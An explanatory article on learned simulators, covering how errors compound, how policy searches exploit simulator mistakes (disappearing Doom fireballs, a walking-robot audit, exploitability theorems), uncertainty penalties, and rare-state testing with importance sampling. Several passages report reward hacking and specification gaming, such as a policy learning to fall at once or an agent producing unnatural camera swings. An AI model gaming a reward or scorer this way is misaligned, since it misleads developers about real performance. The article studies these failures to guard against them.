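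Multi-step training also takes more computation, since each update has to work back through K predictions. In weather models, it adds to the blurring caused by squared-error training. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, it makes runs steadier but leaves them with too little fine detail.

A cheaper method is to add random noise to the training inputs and keep the recorded next state as the target. The network learns to treat a slightly wrong state as if it were the right one, which lowers its sensitivity to its own errors. The cost is easiest to see in one dimension. Let the true step be P(u) = 1.05u, where u has mean zero and variance S, and let the simulator be f(u) = au. With noise ξ of variance 0.1S, the expected loss is

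E[(a(u + ξ) − 1.05u)²] = (a − 1.05)²S + 0.1a²S

which is smallest at a = 1.05/1.1, or about 0.955. Errors now shrink by 4.5% a step, but so does every real disturbance that ought to grow by 5%. A flexible network with many inputs can lose less than this, because random noise mostly pushes a state in directions that real states do not take, and the network can learn to damp those directions alone.

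Noise helps only if the simulator already amplifies its own errors too much. Bangera and Gupta compared noise with their own method, which trains the simulator to respond to small changes as the true solver does. The two methods did about equally well on small networks with amplification ratios above 1.25. Below that ratio, each method improved at most one of 17 networks by more than 10%.

Their own method brought the ratio down to about 1, but it typically raised the one-step error by a factor of 2.2 in the small networks whose ratio had started above 1.25. The long-run error was multiplied by roughly 2.2 divided by the original ratio, so it would fall to about a third if that ratio were 7 and rise by a tenth if it were 2.

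Users can also keep rollouts short and restart each one from a true state. With L = 1.05, the error bound after ten steps is 12.6ε, so ten runs of ten steps have a much lower bound than one run of 100. Weather services do something similar when they start a new forecast from current observations. But ten-step runs cannot capture anything that takes longer to develop, such as a slow change of climate or a reaction that happens only once every few microseconds. They also start from recorded states, so they seldom get far into regions missing from the record.

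### Stable and wrong

Multi-step training and noise may give a network new inputs, but the targets still come from the same record of the reference system. If that record contains no strong cyclones, as in the data from which Sun and colleagues had deleted them, a network trained in either way still has no example of how one intensifies. It may learn to pull an unfamiliar storm back toward familiar weather, which would stabilize the run but make the forecast worse. In Singh's main comparison, 17 robot simulators did worse after 100 steps than a forecast of no change, and 15 of those 17 did not amplify small errors.

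About a third of the runs of NeuralGCM, a climate simulator that combines physical equations with learned parts, became unstable before reaching 30 years. But Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran another climate simulator, ACE2, for 1,000 years with the same yearly cycle of sea temperatures and saw no drift. They then ran a version trained on a physics-based climate model, with the oceans warming as they really did but carbon dioxide held at its 1940 level. Much of the warming near the surface disappeared, mainly over land at high latitudes, although warmer seas and shrinking sea ice should have produced most of it. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide had risen together in the training data, so the network had little data for learning their separate effects.

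ACE2-SOM made a related error. Its training data came from climates already in balance with one, two or four times the present carbon dioxide. After a sudden quadrupling, its atmosphere reached the new balance in about 90 days, which was far too fast given how slowly the ocean beneath it warms, and violated energy conservation. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* reports that a later version separated the effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide much better. Its training data included added simulations in which the two varied independently, yet had about a quarter fewer samples than that of either earlier model.

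## How a policy or design search exploits the simulator's errors

When people use a simulator to choose, for example, a robot policy or a material's composition, they search through many candidates and keep those with the highest predicted scores. This search also keeps candidates that score well only because the simulator is wrong about them, which is called model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the learned model misestimates, and so earning high returns that do not carry over to the real environment.

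### Choosing the best of many scores

Suppose a chemist uses a simulator to score 1,000 candidate materials that are in fact equally good. Each score is the true value plus an independent error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The errors average nearly zero over the whole list, but the chemist picks the candidate with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. The simulator therefore overrates the chosen material by about 3.24σ on average. With ten candidates it would overrate it by 1.54σ, and with a million by 4.86σ.

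Real candidates differ in quality, so selection does some good. If the true values also have a standard deviation of σ, the winner's score is on average 4.58σ above a typical candidate's. Half of this lead is error, so the chemist expects a material 4.58σ better than average but gets one 2.29σ better.

A rare region that barely affects the average error can still decide the result of a search, because errors usually differ in size between regions and selection favours the candidates with the largest ones. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and, using the error sizes from the earlier two-region example, 999 have errors of typical size 0.1 and one unusual candidate has an error of typical size 2. The best of the 999 will score about 0.32 too high. The unusual candidate beats that score about 44% of the time, and when it does, the simulator overrates it by about 1.8. If ten of the 1,000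 candidates are unusual, one of them wins more than 99% of the time.

Similar candidates tend to have similar errors, which reduces the effect. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the winner's error exceeds the average error by 3.24σ√(1 − ρ), or about 1.02σ when ρ is 0.9. The chemist can also recalculate the leading candidates with the reference system. This corrects their values, but it does not recover a good material that missed the shortlist because the simulator underrated it.

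### How a search moves toward the errors

Policy training scores some policies, changes them in the direction that raised the score, and repeats this many times, rather than choosing from a fixed list. The simulator's errors therefore steer the search toward policies that look better than they are and away from those that look worse. Even if these errors average zero over all policies, they will tend to favour the policies that the search ends up with.

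A small example shows how far this can go. Let x measure how much a policy departs from the recorded behaviour, and let its true score be −x², so that the recorded behaviour, x = 0, is the best. The recordings cover x from −1 to 1. Suppose the simulator's score is

−x² + 0.2x³

The error is at most 0.2 within the recorded range. Further out, the error grows faster than the true score falls, so the predicted score rises above zero beyond x = 5. At x = 6, the predicted score is 7.2 and the true score is −36.

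A search that starts at 0 and takes small steps stays at 0, because the predicted score falls until x is about 3.3. A search that also tries large changes can get past the dip, and from there every further increase in x raises the predicted score. In this case the more thorough search finds the worse policy, which is what Krakovna and colleagues warned of.

An error can also mislead a search that takes small steps, though it often does less harm. The true score is flat at its optimum, so a search there follows only the slope of the error. If the true score is −x² and the simulator's score is −x² + 0.2x, the search moves from the true optimum at x = 0 to x = 0.1, where the simulator predicts a score of 0.01 but the true score is −0.01.

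A search for a stable arrangement of atoms works the same way, except that it moves toward lower predicted energy. It can stop at the false minima that Cărare and colleagues found in learned potentials.

### The fireballs in a learned Doom

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known early case. The policy was trained entirely inside a learned simulator of a scene from the computer game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player moves left or right to avoid them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a maximum of 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

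The learned game consisted of two networks. One compressed each video frame into 64 numbers. The other, trained on recordings of random play, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The policy was a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers. The search tried 64 versions of it at a time, scored each by its average result over 16 simulated games, and moved the next 64 toward the better ones.

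In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some simulated games. When a fireball began to form, the policy's movements made it disappear. This does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually fails because it visits states far from the training distribution, where the model is wrong. The policy also received the predicting network's internal state as an input, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the simulation. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

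To remedy this, they made the learned game less predictable. The second network gave a range of possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controlled how randomly the simulation drew from that range. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each policy in the real game. The figures after ± show how much scores varied between single games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
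|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the policies trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better than chance there, despite scoring almost perfectly in the learned game. The policy trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the learned one and beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820. An exploit such as putting out a fireball depends on a particular response from the simulator, and randomness makes that response unreliable. Too much randomness makes the learned game so hard that the policy learns less, as the lower score at 1.30 suggests.

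The disappearing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the results at temperature 0.10, because the policy's own movements made the fireballs disappear. At 0.10, the simulated monsters failed to shoot whatever the policy did, because the simulation never switched to the outcomes in which a fireball forms. Almost any policy would have scored near 2,100, so the search could gain little by finding policies that dodged or exploited a loophole. The best temperature is known only from tests in the real game. Someone who could not run those tests would have had to rely on the scores in the middle column, which favor 0.10.

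### When a simulator ranks two policies the wrong way round

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, ask when a simulator can mislead a choice between policies at all. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π in the reference system, and Ĵ(π) its expected total in the simulator. A reward t steps ahead counts with weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. They call the simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

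J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

This means the simulator scores the worse policy higher. The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, even if no search finds it, so it is broader than model exploitation in the usual sense.

Their simplest result concerns non-stationary policies, which may use a different rule at each time step. They prove that the simulator reverses the order of at least one pair of these policies unless either system gives every policy the same score or both systems rank all policies identically, ties included.

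The proof works by mixing policies. Suppose the two rankings differ but contain no reversal. Then some pair of policies must tie on one score but not the other, say J(π) = J(π′) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′). Take a third policy whose true score is different. If its true score is lower, mix a little of it into π, and if it is higher, mix a little into π′. The scores of a mixture change in proportion to the amount added, so a small enough amount breaks the true tie in favour of π′ while leaving π ahead in the simulator, which is a reversal.

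Most trained policies are stationary, meaning they use the same rule at every step, and their scores do not mix so simply. For these policies, Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider small changes to the action probabilities. If some change raises the score in one system and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. They show that if no such change exists anywhere, the two systems must rank all policies identically. The result also holds among policies within any fixed margin of the best score, so a developer cannot avoid reversals by considering only good policies.

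This result does not cover a finite list of policies. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues studied a similar question for reward hacking, where the environment stays the same but two reward functions rank policies differently. They showed that for almost any finite list of policies and any reward function, some different, informative reward function never reverses the ranking. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no such guarantee for simulators and describe this as bad news. But in their counterexample, every possible simulator ranks the three policies in the same order, so no simulator could mislead anyone choosing among them. The lack of a general rule for finite lists does not show that reversals are common in such lists.

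The two problems are connected in one direction, because every case of a misleading simulator has a matching case of a misleading reward. From a reversed pair of policies, Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a second reward function that would produce the same reversal in the reference system without a simulator. They count how often each policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight, and use the difference between the two sets of counts as the new reward.

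The converse is false. If one reward function gives reward only for pressing a left button and another only for pressing a right button, they rank policies in opposite orders. But a simulator's errors about what happens next cannot change how often a policy that always presses left presses left. The construction links the two problems mathematically, but people would be unlikely to choose the constructed reward for a real task.

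A proof that some reversal exists does not show how large it is. In the example above with score −x² + 0.2x, the simulator scores x = 0.1 above x = 0. This is a reversal, but choosing x = 0.1 lowers the true score by only 0.01. The proof also does not show how likely a search is to end at the worse policy of a reversed pair. A simulator could reverse many pairs of mediocre policies and still give the best policy the highest score. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety, and they go on to study reversals above a minimum size.

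### The simulation lemma and the safe horizon

The largest possible reversal depends on how far the simulator's score for a policy can differ from the true score. The standard result on this difference is the simulation lemma, which compares runs of the same policy in the simulator and the true system, from the same starting state and with all rewards between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the true probabilities of the next state and the simulator's. If both runs are in the same state, one can pair their random draws so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ.

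After t steps, the two runs are still together with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, so their expected rewards at that step differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Adding up these differences with their discounts gives

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ Σₜ γᵗ[1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

where h = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. Call the right-hand side B. The highest possible total reward is h. For δ = 0.01, B is 1 when h is 11, and about 50 when h is 100.

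Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved that no smaller bound holds in general. They note that the original version was too loose to be meaningful at commonly used discount factors. A common older form is h(h − 1)δ. For h = 100 and δ = 0.02, it allows an error of 198, although no policy can score above 100. The tight version gives 66 for the same values.

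Bhamidipaty and colleagues use B to rule out large reversals. Suppose the true scores of two policies differ by more than ε and the simulator's scores differ by more than ε in the opposite direction. The simulator's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε. But they cannot add up to more than 2B, so a reversal of this size is impossible if B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon,

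H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If ε = 1, the largest reward a policy can get in a single step, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold. A rougher rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10 and 100 steps.

The same bound limits the loss from choosing the policy that scores highest in the simulator. That policy's simulated score is at least as high as that of the truly best policy, and each simulated score is within B of the true one, so its true score is at most 2B below the best. For δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 11.

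These are worst cases. In the example that reaches the bound, one action keeps the system in a rewarding state, and the other has a probability δ of moving it permanently to a state with no reward. The simulator swaps the two actions. Few simulators will be wrong in this way, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that real reversals may be much smaller than the bound allows.

The more serious difficulty is that a held-out test cannot measure δ, because δ is a maximum over every state and action. If the simulator gets one rare state completely wrong, δ is 1 and B is h − 1, almost the whole possible score. The theorems also assume a finite number of states, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously. If a simulator predicts a single next angle that is wrong by a thousandth of a degree, its total variation distance from a reference system that always produces the correct angle is 1. For such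 simulators, the safe horizon explains why errors matter more in longer runs, but it gives no usable number.

### A walking robot and recordings without a fall

Singh provides the most detailed recent case. Besides running the tests of one-step error and multi-step training discussed in the previous section, he trained policies inside the simulators and checked whether they could walk. His report is a single-author preprint from November 2026 that no independent group has reproduced, and he ran nothing on a physical robot.

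Singh audited the Robotic World Model, a simulator that predicts the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its developers released the code, one trained copy of the simulator, a walking policy and 200 seconds of recorded walking. Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained his own versions on the recording and then trained policies in both the released copy and his own. His reference system was a physics model of the robot that he had built by hand. The developers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 test episodes in this physics model, which suggests that the model is realistic enough to test walking.

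In a first trial, a policy trained in the released simulator fell in 10% of the test episodes. Policies trained in three of Singh's own simulators fell in every test episode, even though their average training scores were higher (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07 for the released simulator's policy). High scores inside the simulator combined with failure outside it are the typical sign of model exploitation. The comparison of scores is rough, because only the released simulator applied a penalty for uncertain predictions.

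Singh traces the failures mainly to the recording, in which the robot never falls. The network that predicts when an episode ends therefore had no example of a fall to learn from. In the three simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, although the same policies fell every time in the physics model. When he gave these simulators the true movements up to a fifth of a second before a fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. A policy training in them could therefore stagger into almost any posture without penalty.

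Failure to predict falls cannot be the whole explanation, because the released simulator also missed all eight such falls by the policy trained in it. The policies differed more clearly in how far they strayed from the training data. The failed policies' simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from that data as those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator.

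Part of that distance came from the commands used in training. The robot was trained to walk at many different speeds and turning rates, and only 12.8% of these commands were close to one of the 21 in the recording. Even a policy that didn't exploit the simulator's errors would have had to reach states outside the data to follow the rest.

More data did not solve the problem, though this was a poor test. Singh generated 6 million transitions in the physics model, including heavily disturbed and random motion, and trained new simulators on them. The most accurate one had lower errors than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when he ran the developers' policy inside it, the robot fell in 39% of episodes, whereas it never fell inside the released simulator.

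He attributes part of this to his own mistakes. His training program scaled the robot's measurements differently from the developers', which gave too little weight to body tilt and vertical speed. The simulators were also trained on only about a tenth to a fifth of the 6 million transitions. The result shows that a simulator can have a low error on recorded motion and still be unsuitable for a policy, but it is weak evidence of how well a simulator properly trained on all 6 million transitions would perform.

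### Eighteen copies with lower error

To avoid those flaws, Singh started with the released simulator, which was known to work, and trained it a little further on data from his physics model. He saved 18 copies after different amounts of extra training, from 5 to 320 steps, and trained two or three policies in each copy. A policy's walking score measures how closely the robot follows the requested speed and turning rate, and all time after a fall counts as zero. The developers' policy scores 0.94, standing still scores 0.07, and the two policies from the unchanged simulator scored 0.61 and 0.57. A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

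All 18 copies predicted held-out walking in the physics model better than the unchanged simulator did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, 20 extra training steps were enough to cause failure in every run, and at a tenth of that rate 160 were enough. Choosing the three copies with the lowest one-step prediction error would have selected three that failed, and so would choosing by eight-step error.

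The policies may have exploited errors outside the recorded motion, but the results also fit other explanations. Each simulated run in policy training lasts 100 steps, and at that length only 2 of the 18 copies had a lower error than the unchanged simulator. So the extra training had made most copies worse at that length, much as with the simulators in the previous section. In most copies, it also made the predictions differ more from one another, which raised the penalty for walking. Singh says he does not know why the more accurate copies gave worse policies.

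Singh's planned statistical tests did not settle which measure of a simulator best predicts whether its policies will walk. In a secondary analysis, the best predictor was a trial run of the developers' policy inside each simulator. Two measures from this trial had rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.79 with the walking scores. But all the simulators descend from the released one, so the trial may mostly measure how far each copy had moved from it. Singh also chose amounts of extra training on both sides of the point of failure, so 13 out of 18 does not estimate how often such training does harm. With only 500 updates, even his best policies were immature, and in a larger test they still fell in 31 to 45% of episodes.

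### Penalising uncertain predictions

The usual defence against model exploitation is to train several models and subtract their disagreement from the reward. Let r be the reward for an action a in state s, and u the ensemble disagreement about what happens next. The policy then trains on

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where the penalty weight λ is a number that the developer chooses. If λu is always at least as large as the amount by which the simulator's error inflates the score, the penalised score is never higher than the true one. A policy that does well under the penalty must then do at least as well in reality. A stricter method, MOReL, ends the simulated run when a transition is too uncertain, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that it comes with strong guarantees about the resulting policy. Both methods depend on the disagreement being large where the errors are.

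RWM-U, the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, applies such a penalty to the spread among five predictions. Singh compared this spread with the released simulator's actual errors in the recorded episodes. At 100 steps, their rank correlation was 0.90, so the spread was usually larger when the error was larger. But only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than one standard deviation of the spread, compared with the 68% expected from a well-calibrated estimate with normally distributed errors.

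The spread was too small by a factor that grew during the run. To cover 68% of the errors, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 after one step, by 31 after 100 steps and by 42 after 368. If the factor were constant, the developer could correct for it by making λ larger. Because it grows, a λ that is right for the first step gives only about a fifth of the necessary penalty at the hundredth, while one that is right for the hundredth is almost five times too large at the start, where it discourages the policy from useful actions.

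The rank correlation is also partly due to rollout depth, because errors grow along any rollout and so correlate with any number that grows with time. When Singh compared cases from the same run and the same depth, the correlation fell to 0.42. The released simulator may have trained on these episodes, which contain only normal walking. A policy search looks for other states, and the figures do not show how well the spread ranks errors there.

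Part of the problem is the ensemble's design. The five predictions come from a single network with five output layers, and any two share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Five independently trained networks were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, though still far too confident. The released program also averages the five predictions at every step and uses the average as the next input for all five, which keeps them from diverging. When Singh let each one continue from its own prediction, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

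He could also correct much of the error in the spread's scale afterwards. He fitted a separate multiplier for each length of run on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth, which brought the coverage within ten percentage points of the target at all six lengths. Large errors were still more frequent than the corrected spread implied, and at 100 steps two standard deviations covered 84% of the errors instead of 95%. These large errors matter most for a policy search, because selection favours the largest errors.

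Rescaling the penalty doesn't correct an error that all the models share. Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an individual part. Disagreement measures only the individual part. If 1,000 equally good policies have the same disagreement, they all get the same penalty, and the search picks the one with the most favourable shared error. If that error has a standard deviation of σ, it averages 3.24σ for the chosen policy, as in the first example, whatever the value of λ. Shared errors are common in practice. For example, three learned weather models missed the same records.

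A penalty that is too large can itself lead to specification gaming. While the developers' policy walks, the average disagreement is 0.46 in the released simulator, but it was between 1.08 and 2.04 in the simulators that Singh trained on the 6 million transitions. He kept the same penalty weight, so the penalty was larger. In one of these simulators, episodes shrank from 228 steps to one during training. The penalty for staying upright outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to fall immediately.

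The audit therefore supports using disagreement to rank states by risk, provided developers check its scale for each simulator and run length. It does not measure how much protection the penalty gives, because Singh does not report comparing policies trained in the same simulator with and without it.

### Where training inside a simulator works

Model exploitation is a hazard of learned simulators, but many policies trained in them work. The Doom policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 exceeded the score required to solve the real game without ever practising in it. The RWM-U paper reports that policies trained from recorded data alone were transferred to a physical robot, which is a stronger test than any in the audit.

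Short simulated runs help, as the safe horizon would suggest. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans a few steps ahead in a learned simulator, carries out the first action and then plans again from the resulting state. In a task where a two-jointed pendulum must swing itself upright, predicted and actual returns differed little in ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper gives the short horizon and constant replanning as the likely reasons. The task is simple, and learned simulators of other tasks may be less accurate.

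In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) went further and trained policies for robot arms on complete simulated attempts at a task. Their simulator generates video of what the robot's camera would show, hundreds of frames at a time. They report that the policies needed fewer real trials than policies trained directly on real attempts and performed better, both in a conventional simulator and on physical robots. Some policies also corrected their own mistakes in ways the human demonstrations had not shown.

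Zhu and colleagues met the same gap in the data as Singh. Most recorded demonstrations succeed, so a simulator trained on them alone could not show failures convincingly. They therefore trained it further on the policy's own attempts, including failed ones. A separate network classified the video of each simulated attempt as a success or failure, and that classification was the policy's only reward. They chose this simple reward partly to avoid reward hacking, but the classifier is also a learned model, and a policy could in principle find videos that it wrongly classifies as successes. The trials on physical robots are the best evidence that this did not happen much.

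## Testing a simulator where data are rare

Trials on physical robots, such as those run by Zhu and colleagues, are convincing but slow, and they come late in a project. A developer can find many errors earlier by comparing the simulator's predictions with the reference system's behavior in states chosen for the comparison.

### A separate score for each region

The simplest improvement on an ordinary held-out test is to divide the test states into regions and report the error and number of tests for each. In the two-region example, the rare region has probability 0.001, so 1,000 ordinary tests include about one rare state. Reporting that region separately, with its count of one, makes it clear that there are too few tests to measure the error there, which readers could not see from the overall score.

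The tester should define the regions before seeing any errors, using conditions that users care about and can observe in advance, such as lithium ions less than one ångström apart or a robot tilted by more than 20 degrees. Defining regions by the outcome would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

Choosing regions after seeing the results can make chance variation look like a simulator failure. Suppose a simulator is equally accurate in 20 regions, and each measured error has a standard error of s. The worst of the 20 will typically look about 1.9s worse than the average, even though the simulator is no less accurate there. Someone who spots a suspicious region in the results can still investigate it, but should measure its error again on new tests.

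In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) tested a learned simulator of the video game Minecraft on both kinds of region. They sorted short clips of play by thresholds on the player's actions, such as an average camera turn of more than 8 degrees or a button held down for more than 30% of the clip, and used the same thresholds for every version of the simulator. They also reported errors on the tenth of test clips where the original simulator's error was highest. Part of that error is chance, so the original probably looks slightly worse on those clips than it would on new ones of the same kind.

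### What a test without failures shows

Sometimes the tester only asks whether each prediction stayed within an agreed tolerance. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test without failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

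For 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%. The rare region in the example makes up only 0.1% of all states, so the simulator could fail in every state there and still be within the bound. With 500 clean tests inside the region, the tester could conclude that the simulator fails in at most 0.6% of the region's states, which adds at most 6 in a million to the overall failure rate. Ordinary testing would take half a million clean tests to give a bound of 6 in a million.

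The tests must be independent, so 500 neighbouring grid cells in one heat wave may count as only a few tests. Each bound also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of regions. With 20 regions, using 6/n instead of 3/n keeps that chance to about 5%.

### Sampling rare states and correcting for it

A tester who deliberately chooses many rare states cannot simply average the errors, because the rare ones would then count far too much. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of state x in actual use, q(x) its probability under the tester's sampling, and ℓ(x) the simulator's loss there, for example its squared error. The average loss in use is

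Σₓ p(x)ℓ(x) = Σₓ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over states drawn from q. The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. The tester therefore draws n states from q, multiplies each loss by its weight and averages:

L̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ)ℓ(xᵢ)

In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) shows that this estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every state that contributes to the true average.

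In the two-region example, the typical error is 0.1 in the common region and 2 in the rare one. Suppose each of 1,000 tests is equally likely to come from either region. A common state then has the weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, and a rare state has the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. With 500 tests from each region, the expected result is

L̂ = (500 × 1.998 × 0.1² + 500 × 0.002 × 2²) / 1,000 = 0.01399

This is the same average as before, and its square root is 0.118. But the rare region now has about 500 tests instead of one, which is enough to measure the error there to within about 3% if the errors are roughly normal.

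The common region, which makes up nearly all of actual use, now gets only half of the tests. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If all the losses have the same variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²/nₑ, where nₑ is the effective sample size. As the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, nₑ equals n when all the weights are equal and drops toward 1 when one weight dominates. Here nₑ is 1,000²/1,996, or about 501, so by this measure the 1,000 tests estimate the overall average about as well as 501 ordinary tests would.

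In this example, however, the measure is far too pessimistic, because the losses vary much more in the rare region. An ordinary test of 1,000 states gives very different results depending on whether it includes zero, one or two rare states. If the errors in each region are normal, the standard error is about 0.0069 (half the true value of L) for the ordinary estimate and about 0.0007 for the reweighted one. An ordinary test would need about 96,000 states to match the reweighted estimate.

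*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out that the same weighted samples can estimate one quantity well and another disastrously. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) gives an extreme example. X has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, but the samples come from a normal distribution centred on 2.326 instead. This reduces the variance of the estimated probability that X exceeds 2.326 by a factor of 37, but increases the variance of the estimated mean of X by a factor of 1,433.

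The weights also depend on how common the rare region is. If 10 of 10,000 recorded states fall in it, its true share is uncertain by about a third, and so is its contribution to the average, however many tests the tester runs there. For atoms at a fixed temperature, the Boltzmann factor gives the relative probabilities of arrangements but not their absolute probabilities. The tester can then divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which Owen calls self-normalized importance sampling.

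### How importance sampling fails

A few very large weights can make the estimate almost worthless. Owen wanted to estimate the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length, which takes about 18 days on average, would take more than 70 days. When he made every task four times as long on average, many of the simulated projects were long, but one of the 10,000 had 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size was 4.9. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 simulated projects, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 1%, and its variance was about 1,200 times smaller than that of ordinary sampling.

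A tester can see when the effective sample size is low, but may get no warning when the sample misses a whole region. Suppose that, in the two-region example, the tester draws 99.9% of the tests from the rare region. A common state would then have a weight of 999, but there is a 37% chance that 1,000 tests include none. In that case all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, even though the estimated loss is 0.004 instead of 0.014. The tester could still notice that the weights average 0.001 instead of about 1. But if the sample missed a region of probability 0.001, the average weight would fall by only 0.001, too little to notice.

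Methods that adjust the sampling automatically can miss regions too. Owen tried the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves the sampling distribution toward the most extreme cases found so far. His test system had two independent normal inputs and failed if either exceeded 6. The sampling distribution moved toward one kind of failure and missed the other, so the estimated failure probability was about half the true value. He recommends mixing several sampling distributions, one for each known kind of failure.

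Hesterberg's safeguard is the defensive mixture, in which a fraction λ of the tests comes from the ordinary distribution p:

q = λp + (1 − λ)q₀

Here q₀ is the distribution rich in rare states. Since q is never less than λp, no weight can exceed 1/λ. Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. In his example with the normal distribution, λ = 0.1 increased the mean squared error of the estimated tail probability by only about a tenth and reduced that of the estimated mean from about 16 to 0.1. The equal split in the two-region example similarly keeps every weight at or below 2. A defensive mixture limits the damage from a badly chosen q₀, but the tests it draws from p will seldom reach a rare region that nobody knows about.

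Weighting cannot correct errors in the reference system either. In the comparison of heat records, the physics-based forecast was the best or the worst of four models depending on which data set served as the truth. If the reference is always off by 1 in a rare region, a simulator that matches the real system there will appear to have an error of 1, and further tests will only make that figure more precise. This risk is greater in rare regions because people have had fewer chances to check the reference there. Chemists can repeat some tests with a more accurate method than DFT and check whether the two references differ by much less than the simulator's error.

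### Searching for errors in unknown places

All of this requires the tester to know which rare states to sample. If nobody knows where the simulator fails, the tester can run an adversarial search for states where the simulator's predictions differ most from the reference system, which requires checking each candidate against that system. Other searches inside learned simulators often reach such states unintentionally, and *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) suggests that this is one reason why planners that gradually improve a sequence of actions have had limited success.

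Güzel and colleagues trained an agent to do this search. Their simulator predicts Minecraft video from the preceding frames and the player's actions, and they first trained it on recordings of people looking for caves. The agent then played the real game while the simulator predicted the result of the same actions, and the agent's reward was the prediction error. Periodically, they trained the simulator further on an equal mix of human recordings and the agent's play, favouring the play with the largest errors, so the agent then had to look for new errors.

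They also penalised the agent for departing from a policy trained on videos of people playing. The agent with the weakest penalty ended up swinging the camera about twice as fast as those with stronger penalties. It caused large errors in the simulator, but training on them helped little, and it contributed none of the new combinations of actions that the other agents found. This is specification gaming, since the developers wanted errors that could arise in realistic play. Hawke (2026) explains in *Introducing PROWL* that the penalty keeps the agent from exploiting the simulator with unnatural actions. However, the penalty also narrows the search, which matters because a policy trained inside the simulator may behave in ways that no human player would.

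The search found clips that the simulator predicted badly. The original simulator's error was 0.826 on 384 clips collected this way, compared with 0.557 on held-out recordings of people looking for caves. The errors are root-mean-square differences between compressed versions of the predicted and actual frames.

To separate the effect of the search from that of extra training, Güzel and colleagues trained a second copy for the same amount of time on play by the human-like policy. They tested all three versions on 300 clips of human play from tasks that none of the versions had trained on. The motion error is the difference, in pixels, between each point's movement in the predicted video and its actual movement.

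| Simulator | Frame error, all clips | Frame error, hardest tenth | Motion error, all clips | Motion error, hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.651 | 0.989 | 28.2 | 37.1 |
| Further training on human-like play | 0.645 | 0.917 | 25.6 | 31.6 |
| Further training on the agent's finds | 0.629 | 0.903 | 24.6 | 29.4 |
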